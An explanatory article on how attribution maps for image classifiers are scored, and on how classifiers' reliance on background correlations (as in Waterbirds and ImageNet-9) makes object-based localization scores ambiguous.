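# Background correlations as a confound in testing attribution methods, and the use of synthetic images to remove it

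## Image classifiers, attribution maps and how the maps are scored

An attribution method assigns each pixel of a picture a number for its importance to a trained image classifier's output. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the picture, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. People use these maps to check what a classifier has learned, for instance whether a network that detects tumours in scans relies on the tumour. A common test of the methods themselves measures how much of the map falls on the object, meaning the pixels that show what the image's label names. All other pixels count as background. The test is fair if the classifier relied on the object. With photographs, it may have relied partly on the background, since some backgrounds go with some labels (cows tend to stand on grass), so researchers have built synthetic images in which they control that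 link.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is stored as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^o$ from this list to one score per class, where $d$ is the number of input numbers and $o$ is the number of classes. The score of class $c$ for image $x$ is $f_c(x)$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but attribution methods are usually applied to the raw score, because a class's probability can rise just from a fall in the scores of other classes.

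Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which process the image in layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, and these grids get coarser in later layers. Between layers, the network usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the filters until the scores agree with the labels of the training images, but it does not specify which pixels the network must use.

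An attribution method takes a network, an image and a class, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Many methods produce a number for each of a pixel's three colour values, and there is no settled way to merge these into one number per pixel. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried ten ways and reported the best one for each method.

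### The attribution methods

The simplest method scores each pixel by the gradient, $R_i=\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the class score would change for a tiny change in that pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, $f_c(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ gives the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the components of the gradient.

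Raw gradient maps look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this is because the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that no human could tell apart. They add random noise to the image $n$ times, compute a gradient map each time and average the maps. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that raising $n$ above 50 made little visible difference.

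Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $R_i=x_i\cdot\partial f_c/\partial x_i$. In a linear classifier, the product $w_i x_i$ is what the pixel adds to the score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value zero always gets zero importance, so if zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map.

Integrated Gradients deals with a different weakness of the gradient, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, moves in a straight line to the real image and adds up the gradients on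 the way:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is $2\times0.5=1$, the whole rise in output. In general, the attributions sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always gives equal credit to variables that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a later taxonomy, cautions against reading too much into such results, because each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

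Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation alter the backward pass, the layer-by-layer computation from output to input that normally yields the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. The result is a sharp picture of the features that push the score up, but it is no longer a true gradient.

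Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the class score itself and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division down to the pixels. If unit $i$ has activation $z_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule, leaving out bias terms and a small stabilizing constant, is

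$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP is really a family, since other rules exist (one of them counts only positive contributions) and users often combine several in one network.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k)$. The result has the resolution of that layer, which is 14 by 14 in some of the networks the paper used. Stretching it to the size of the image makes it look like soft blobs.

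LIME and SHAP don't need access to the inside of the network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) explains that both methods divide the image into superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels), alter some patches and record how the output changes. LIME fits a small linear model to many such trials and uses the model's weights to measure the importance of each patch. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Suppose we start from a baseline and restore the patches one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. The Shapley value of a patch is the average change it makes over all possible orders. With $n$ patches there are $n!$ orders, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from a sample.

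Sensible attribution methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the rise evenly, because whichever number is changed second from its baseline value to its input value produces the rise. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

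### Localization scores

A localization score measures how much of an attribution map falls inside a chosen region $G$, usually an object that a person has marked with a box or outline. Below, $R_p$ is the non-negative attribution at pixel $p$, combined across colour channels.

The pointing game considers only the brightest pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, who devised it, count a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the class in question and a miss otherwise:

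$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues computed this for each class and averaged over classes. They also widened the marked region by 15 pixels to avoid penalizing methods with coarse maps. *There and Back Again* (2020), a later comparison of methods, kept the same tolerance. As a baseline, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent on the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, against 79.3 for gradient maps of the network GoogLeNet. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the figures were 27.7 and 42.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a separate score for hard images, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and another class is present.

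Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. One first picks a threshold and keeps the set $P$ of pixels above it, then computes

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}$$

which is 1 only if the kept pixels and the region coincide. A map that marks just a dog's face will do poorly if $G$ is the whole dog, whereas the pointing game would count a hit. The threshold is the tester's choice. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece; Zhang and colleagues used a multiple of the map's mean, tuned for each method, and accepted a box if its IoU with the true one reached 0.5.

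Mass accuracy needs no threshold. It is the attribution inside the region divided by the total attribution:

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}$$

Arras and colleagues proposed this ratio under the name relevance mass accuracy. They also proposed a rank accuracy, which is the share of the map's $K$ brightest pixels that lie in the region, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the region. A uniform map gets a mass accuracy equal to the region's share of the image. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses the same ratio on grids of several images, treating one cell as the region and summing only positive attribution.

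Here is an invented map of 4 by 4 pixels. The object occupies the four pixels in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **5** | **4** | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | **3** | **2** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The brightest pixel, the 6 in the corner, is on the background, so the pointing game without a tolerance margin counts a miss. A threshold of half the maximum keeps the four pixels with values of 3 or more (6, 5, 4 and 3). Three of these are on the object, and the union of the kept pixels and the object contains five pixels, so the IoU is $3/5=0.6$. A threshold of 15 per cent of the maximum keeps all nine non-zero pixels, and the IoU drops to $4/9\approx0.44$. The object has $5+4+3+2=14$ of the total attribution of 25, so the mass accuracy is 0.56, compared with $4/16=0.25$ for a uniform map. If the corner pixel were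 4 instead of 6, the pointing game would count a hit and the mass accuracy would rise to $14/23\approx0.61$, but the IoU at half the maximum would still be 0.6.

### Perturbation tests

The other main family of tests does without a marked object. If a map is right about which pixels matter, deleting those pixels should change the output. In the Deletion test, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, set it out, the tester masks the $k$ most important pixels according to the map, reads the class score, and repeats this for growing $k$. The average of the scores,

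$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}f_c\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels, should be low for a good map, since the score then falls early. Insertion runs the other way and adds pixels to a blank canvas. One can also delete the least important pixels first, in which case a good map keeps the score high for longer.

The network needs a value for every pixel, so testers delete pixels by replacing them with black, the dataset's average colour or noise. This leaves a picture speckled with dots or holes, unlike any photograph in the training set. Training has shaped the network's behaviour only on images like those in that set, so its output on the speckled picture may be close to arbitrary. The score can then fall because the missing pixels mattered or, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, simply because the picture is unlike the training images. Rao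 and colleagues point out that a masked patch can also still affect the output through its shape and position.

Several methods address the difference between masked images and real ones. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15 per cent of the pixels, to keep the images realistic. ROAD fills each gap with a noisy blend of its surroundings, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) favours it over older tests. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) trains a new network on the masked images, so that masked pixels are familiar to it. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image. In their view, ROAR's score reflects which pixels are informative in the data, while attribution methods are meant to show which pixels a particular network uses.

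### Model ground truth and data ground truth

That objection depends on an ambiguity in what counts as a correct map. The data ground truth is the set of pixels that carry information about the label, given how the dataset was produced. The model ground truth is the set of pixels that a particular trained network relies on. The two can differ because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, a network often needs only some of the informative pixels, and an overfitted one may use pixels that are generally uninformative.

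Domeniconi and colleagues give an example in which the data ground truth and the model ground truth differ. Suppose a network learns to detect tumours from x-rays, and every training image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. Both the tumour and the cross identify the label in these data, so the data ground truth contains both. If the network uses only the cross, the model ground truth is the cross. A map that highlights only the cross is correct about the network, although a doctor expecting the tumour would probably call it a bad map.

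Attribution methods aim to recover the model ground truth, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation must show what the network uses, even when that is a spurious correlation. The model ground truth is the harder of the two ground truths to obtain, because the builder of a synthetic dataset decides where the information about the label is but has to examine the trained network to find out which part of that information it uses.

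## How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is zero when $p=1$ and grows as $p$ falls. It does not depend on which pixels raised $p$, so any pattern that helps to predict the label lowers it, whether the pattern is on the object or in the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) add in *Noise or Signal* that a network can also improve its test accuracy by using any correlation that holds in the test images too. A background correlation is a statistical link between background content and the label that is not part of the task. Many papers call it a spurious correlation or a shortcut.

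### How much evidence a background can supply

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this problem, consists of pictures of birds from two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 1,057 waterbirds appear on water and 56 on land, while 184 landbirds appear on water and 3,498 on land (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*). So 95 per cent of the waterbirds but only 5 per cent of the landbirds appear on water.

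A water background is thus $0.95/0.05=19$ times as likely with a waterbird as with a landbird. This number is its likelihood ratio. Suppose the bird itself offers one cue, say a bill of a certain shape, which 90 per cent of waterbirds and 10 per cent of landbirds have. Its likelihood ratio is 9. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so that among waterbirds the bill tells us nothing about the background, and likewise among landbirds. Bayes' rule then multiplies the ratios, which means that their logarithms add:

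$$\ln\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{bill, water})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{bill, water})}=\ln\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})}+\ln 9+\ln 19$$

Since $\ln 9\approx2.20$ and $\ln 19\approx2.94$, the background supplies $2.94/5.14$, or about 57 per cent, of the evidence in the image. If half of each kind of bird appeared on water, the background's ratio would be 1, so its logarithm and its share of the evidence would both be 0.

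The table shows what an ideal classifier would gain from each cue if the two classes were equally common.

| Cues used | Average loss in training | Accuracy, test images split 95/5 | Accuracy, test images split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill only | 0.33 | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Bill and background | 0.12 | 95% | 50% |

Training favours the classifier in the last row, which combines the cues and has the lowest loss, but this classifier gets every bird on an unusual background wrong. For example, it gives a waterbird with the typical bill, standing on land, odds of only 9 to 19 of being a waterbird, a probability of 32 per cent. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this, because the test images are usually a random part of the same collection and share the correlation. On such a test, the classifier that relies on the background scores higher than the one that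 uses only the bill.

For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and background. Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on Waterbirds. It classified 93.6 per cent of the test images correctly, but only 74.9 per cent of those in its worst group. When they removed the 240 training images of birds on unusual backgrounds, overall accuracy fell to 68.4 per cent and worst-group accuracy to 33.4 per cent. The network still did better on its worst group than the ideal classifier in the example, presumably because a real bird offers more than one cue.

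### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Waterbirds has a correlation that its makers chose, but ordinary photographs also contain correlations, and Xiao and colleagues measured how much networks rely on them. They started from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and merged 370 of those classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and made new versions of the test images.

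Two of these versions matter most. In MIXED-SAME, each object sits on a background from another image of its own class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In MIXED-RAND, the background comes from an image of a randomly chosen class. The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

$$\text{background gap}=\text{accuracy on MIXED-SAME}-\text{accuracy on MIXED-RAND}$$

Comparing MIXED-RAND with the original photographs would exaggerate the effect, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2 per cent on the originals, 82.3 on MIXED-SAME and 76.3 on MIXED-RAND. The change in the background's class accounted for only 6 of the roughly 20 points lost.

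Across five networks trained on ImageNet, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points. For ResNet-50, the gap was 6.0 points with ImageNet training and 14.3 with the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues left the cause of the difference open, because training on finer classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points and adding more images had no noticeable effect.

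They also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These reached 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, far above the 11 per cent expected from random guessing. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, they could find a background that made a network predict the background's class. The network classified about 35 per cent of the test images correctly in their original form but failed once the object was on a random background. This last figure probably overstates how much the network relies on backgrounds because, unlike the gap, it is not corrected for the damage done by pasting.

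These numbers come from convolutional networks of 2020 and earlier. Even among these, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that ordinary training produced almost equal accuracy in all groups of ImageNetBG, a benchmark drawn from ImageNet-9, so the benchmark could not be used to tell good remedies from bad ones. This finding does not count against the background gap as a measure of how much a network relies on the background.

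### Small objects and unfamiliar scenes

ImageNet-9 changes the background but keeps the object's original size and position. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied all three. For their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out the box around each object and filled the hole with a generative model to get a background without the object. They resized the box to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel background, either the object's own or a random one.

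The next table gives the accuracy for centred objects. On the unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 scored 80.2 per cent and ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, scored 85.9 per cent.

| Width of object | Share of image | ConvNeXt-Base, own background | ConvNeXt-Base, random background | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
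| 84 pixels | 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 23.4% |
| 56 pixels | 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 45.8% | 11.8% |

Comparing backgrounds at a single object size gives better evidence of reliance on the background than the fall down each column, because the object's pixels are the same in both images. The fall is weak evidence because smaller objects are harder to recognize on any background. For ConvNeXt-Base, the difference between backgrounds grew from 12 points for the largest objects to 39 for the smallest. Position mattered less, as moving the smallest objects from the centre to the corner of a random background lowered the same network's score by another 5 points.

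Some of the difference may come from secondary objects, which Fatima and colleagues note are present in many backgrounds. A network that names one of these objects makes a different kind of error from one that mistakes a dog for a fish because of the surrounding water. They also ran a harsher test, using backgrounds from ten classes, such as gondola and volleyball, that ConvNeXt-Base could often identify with the object removed. The model's accuracy for the largest centred objects was 45.4 per cent on these backgrounds, against 83.2 per cent on the objects' own backgrounds.

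### Models trained on images and text

Many current systems build on vision-language models, such as the early and still widely used CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. CLIP converts each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to make the embeddings of matching pairs similar. It can then classify an image "zero-shot", without further training, by choosing the class name whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

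Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied how such embeddings combine an object with its background by pasting objects onto scenes 300,000 times and comparing each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the object and the scene. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.82 for a version of CLIP and 0.91 for the newer SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for comparable networks trained on ImageNet labels. An embedding that is close to a sum keeps the background's part largely intact, so a linear classifier applied to it adds a score for the object and a score for the background, much as the two logarithms are added in the waterbird example.

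Zaazou and Thomas trained linear classifiers on CLIP and SigLIP 2 embeddings of Waterbirds images. With the usual 95 per cent correlation between bird type and background, worst-group accuracy was 61.6 per cent for CLIP and 67.4 per cent for SigLIP 2. With a perfect correlation, it dropped to 24.5 and 21.9 per cent. Pre-training on huge collections of images had evidently not stopped the classifiers from relying on the background.

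Results without further training are more mixed. Roder and Schweighofer tested a large CLIP model zero-shot on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.5 per cent. They also tested CLIP on Spawrious, a dataset of AI-generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert and snow. Its worst-group accuracy there was between 80 and 92 per cent, depending on the version of the test. They suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's training data and are not strongly tied to particular settings in it. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, reached 70.6 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group when prompted to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that instruction.

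A model can lose accuracy on new backgrounds without having relied on the old ones. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. But when they sorted its errors, only 15.6 per cent seemed to come from the background. Confusions between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, were more common. For most of the 18 models they tested, making the object smaller roughly doubled the background's share of the errors. They sorted the errors by checking whether the map from their own attribution method fell on the object or the background, so the breakdown is only as reliable as that method.

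Models that hold conversations about images show a similar weakness. In *ORIC* (2025), Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. They kept the pictures and correct answers but changed the objects so that the scenes suggested the wrong answers. If the right answer was yes, the new object was present but did not suit the scene, such as a vehicle on a baseball field; if it was no, the new object was absent but did suit the scene, such as a sheep in a rural scene with a cow. Four models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed objects and false reports. Li and colleagues attribute the drop purely to the misleading scenes, which seems too strong because the new objects may have been smaller, and a model could mistake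 a cow for a sheep in any setting. On their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. *SpurLens* (2025) counted false reports separately and found that GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects 26 times as often when the picture contained objects or scenery that usually accompany them.

### When a background cue is likely to be learned

Bell and colleagues name three factors that affect how much a classifier relies on the background: how often the background and the label go together, how easily the network can recognize the background, and how hard the object is to recognize. The waterbird example shows the effect of the first and third. If 99 per cent of waterbirds and 1 per cent of landbirds appeared on water, the background's share of the evidence would rise from 57 to 68 per cent. If instead the bill were blurred and its likelihood ratio fell from 9 to 3, the share would rise to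 73 per cent.

To test the factors, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and trained two networks on each version, one normally and one with extra weight on the rare combinations of bird and background. They compared how well the two networks explained the labels of the worst group. The reweighted network's advantage indicates how much harm the correlation did. It grew when the researchers strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and shrank when they added noise to the backgrounds.

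They also built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe in which the continent correlated with the label, but the correlation had little effect. A linear classifier on pre-trained features could not recognize the continent better than chance, and the reweighted network had only a small advantage. A correlation in the data therefore does not prove that the network uses it, which matters to researchers who plant one in a training set to test explanations.

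The size of a cue affects how much a network relies on it, beyond what the cue's correlation with the label would justify. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours were both correlated with the label. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger shape. With a circle four times as large as the square, it relied more on the circle even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

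Hermann and colleagues measured this preference against an ideal classifier, so it is a bias of the network rather than a sensible use of the data. In simpler experiments without images, linear models had little of the bias, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. Backgrounds usually fill more of a picture than the object does, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why networks pick them up so readily. Their image experiments used very simple shapes, but the results of Fatima and colleagues with photographed objects support the same conclusion.

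### Swapping backgrounds during training

If a classifier relies on the background because it correlates with the label, training without that correlation should remove the reliance. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a network on MIXED-RAND images, in which the background is unrelated to the label. The network scored 15 per cent on backgrounds alone, little better than guessing. On MIXED-RAND test images, it scored 17.3 percentage points higher than a network trained on the original images. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background helps predict the label.

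Roder and Schweighofer automated the procedure. They marked by hand which patches of 287 Waterbirds images contained a bird, then trained a small network to do the same for the rest. A second network filled in the background where the birds had been removed. During training, they rotated, shifted or resized each bird and pasted it onto a randomly chosen background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 93.0 per cent. When the original data contained no birds on unusual backgrounds, it rose from 33.4 to 92.2 per cent. A rival method, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, reached 90.7 per cent with those birds in the data but only 15.1 per cent without them, because it had no examples of the rare groups to learn from.

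Ordinary augmentation, which distorts or blends training images without separating object from background, is a poor substitute. Roder and Schweighofer found that a strong version lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9 per cent on Waterbirds without the rare groups. Fatima and colleagues found that augmentation lowered accuracy when the object was in the corner of a random background, but raised it on most other images.

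The benefit of swapping backgrounds varied across versions of the Spawrious test. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5 to 72.5 per cent in one version but stayed at about 89 per cent in the easiest. For vision-language models, Zaazou and Thomas trained the image encoder to give an object nearly the same embedding on every background. Their method kept worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 91 per cent even when bird type and background were perfectly correlated. Training CLIP on the same composites with ordinary class labels gave 71.4 per cent, so the random backgrounds accounted for much, but not all, of the gain.

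The results depend on how cleanly the object is cut out. Zaazou and Thomas reached 91.6 per cent in the worst group with exact outlines, but 82.5 with rectangular boxes, which carry some of the old background along with the bird. Roder and Schweighofer saw a sharp loss from the opposite error, when their outlines were too tight and left parts of the bird in the background. They warn that the network that fills the hole may then fill it with more bird instead of scenery. The next bird pasted onto that background would appear alongside parts of another bird, possibly of the other class.

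## Why background reliance makes a saliency score ambiguous

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow" and an attribution method marks the grass. Either the method is wrong, or the classifier relied on the grass and the method is right. A localization score is low in both cases, because it depends only on the attribution map and the outline of the cow. The table lists the four possible combinations, assuming the classifier uses only one region and the map marks only one.

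| Model uses | Map highlights | Is the map correct? | Object-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | Yes | High |
| Object | Background | No | Low |
| Background | Object | No | High |
| Background | Background | Yes | Low |

A high score can come from a correct map of a model that uses the object or from an incorrect map of a model that uses the background. A low score is just as ambiguous. Han and Kim (2026) explain in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* that overlap compares a map with an annotation, not with the model. The model affects the score only through the map being tested.

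Real photographs provide approximate examples of all four cases. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM to MobileNet, a small convolutional network. For each saliency map, the study kept the top 1 per cent of pixels, measured the share inside the box around the object, and recorded the network's confidence in the class when given only those pixels.

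| Photograph | What Grad-CAM marked | Grad-CAM: share in box | Grad-CAM: confidence | Integrated Gradients: share in box | Integrated Gradients: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachutist, blue sky | Sky | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Parachutist, grey sky | Sky | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Building at sunset | Orange sky inside the box | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Dog | Mostly grass | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

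The two sky maps both score zero, but the blue sky was enough for the network to recognize the class and the grey sky was not. The building maps also have almost the same score, but only one of them contains pixels that the network could use. These confidences need careful interpretation because they only show which pixels are sufficient. In the first photograph, the sky and the parachute were each sufficient, so the network may have used either or both in the full image. A picture reduced to 1 per cent of its pixels is also very unlike a training image.

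Han and Kim tested the same point on a larger scale, with two networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate what fraction of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out per beat. They replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and compared the change in the estimate with the change from replacing an equal area somewhere else. They did the same for the part of the attribution map that lay outside the ventricle. For one network, VideoMAE, neither replacement moved the estimate in 62 per cent of cases. The maps in those cases still overlapped the ventricle 3.39 times as much as random maps did, only slightly less than the 3.55 times for all cases.

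They also tested whether a high overlap identifies the cases in which the network depended on the ventricle. When a case with strong dependence was paired with one without, the dependent case had the higher overlap 52 per cent of the time for VideoMAE and 67 per cent for the other network, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Their replacement keeps the region's brightness but destroys its structure, so a network that relied only on the region's brightness or position would wrongly count as not using the ventricle.

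### An exact map that loses to an edge detector

Suppose a classifier gets 30 per cent of its evidence for "cow" from the cow and 70 per cent from the grass. An exact attribution method gives each region its true share, so its mass accuracy, the share of attribution that falls on the cow, is 0.30.

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier. If the cow has crisp outlines and the grass is blurred, 90 per cent of the edge signal might fall on the cow. The edge detector would then score 0.90, three times as much as the exact method, even though it overstates the cow's true share by 60 percentage points.

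Now suppose we train the classifier on images whose backgrounds carry no information about the label, and it learns to use only the cow. The exact method then scores 1.00. The edge detector still scores 0.90 if the new images have similar edges, because its map depends only on the image.

| | Classifier takes 30% of its evidence from the object | Classifier takes 100% of its evidence from the object |
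|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Edge detector | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The exact method ranks first only if the classifier takes more than 90 per cent of its evidence from the object. An exact method would score 0.43 on the ideal waterbird classifier from the previous section, which took 57 per cent of its evidence from the background.

When the background carries no information, the exact method correctly scores higher than the edge detector, but only by 0.10. A program that traced the object's outline without using the classifier would tie with the exact method at 1.00.

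*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that one cannot tell the output of an edge detector from the maps of some attribution methods just by looking. Several benchmarks now include such filters as a baseline, among them *XAI-TRIS* (2023), which has four baselines that do not use the model. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), edge filters have beaten more advanced methods in tests where some pixels help the model only by cancelling noise.

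*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends comparing every map with the best trivial control instead of with a random map. In the cow example, this comparison would have revealed a problem, because the exact method scores lower than a filter, but it would not have shown whether the problem was the method or the classifier's reliance on grass.

### How researchers have described the confound

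Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, argue that the pointing game and similar tests confound the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. These tests compare a saliency map with the region that a person expects to matter. For example, a person would expect a model that recognizes baseball bats to use the bat, but the model may have learned that a hitter and a glove usually appear with one. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, and the test would count it as a failure. Kim and colleagues consider this especially damaging because people use attribution maps partly to discover such unexpected cues.

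"Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods" describes a complication missing from the four-case table. A model could rely on the glove when a hitter is present and on the bat otherwise, so the correct region would change from image to image. No single outline of "the object" could then serve as the standard, even for one model and one class. To provide a known standard, the paper introduces SMERF, a synthetic benchmark in which the researchers control what the model relies on.

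Arras and colleagues object to localization tests on photographs for a similar reason. The tests assume that the classifier relies only on the object, which nobody can guarantee for photographs. They cite earlier findings that classifiers fail to recognize a cow on a beach and label an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". The hillside has no object to outline, so every map, even a perfect one, would have an object-based score of zero. Domeniconi and colleagues make the same point about bird species that appear only in front of trees. An outline of the bird is not a valid ground truth, because the model may also use the trees.

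The model can affect the score even when the background is uninformative. Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on a network that answers questions about objects in synthetic scenes with a plain grey background. When they kept only the answers the network gave with a probability above 0.99999, the mean mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90, and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.75. The attribution methods were the same, so part of the score reflected the network's confidence.

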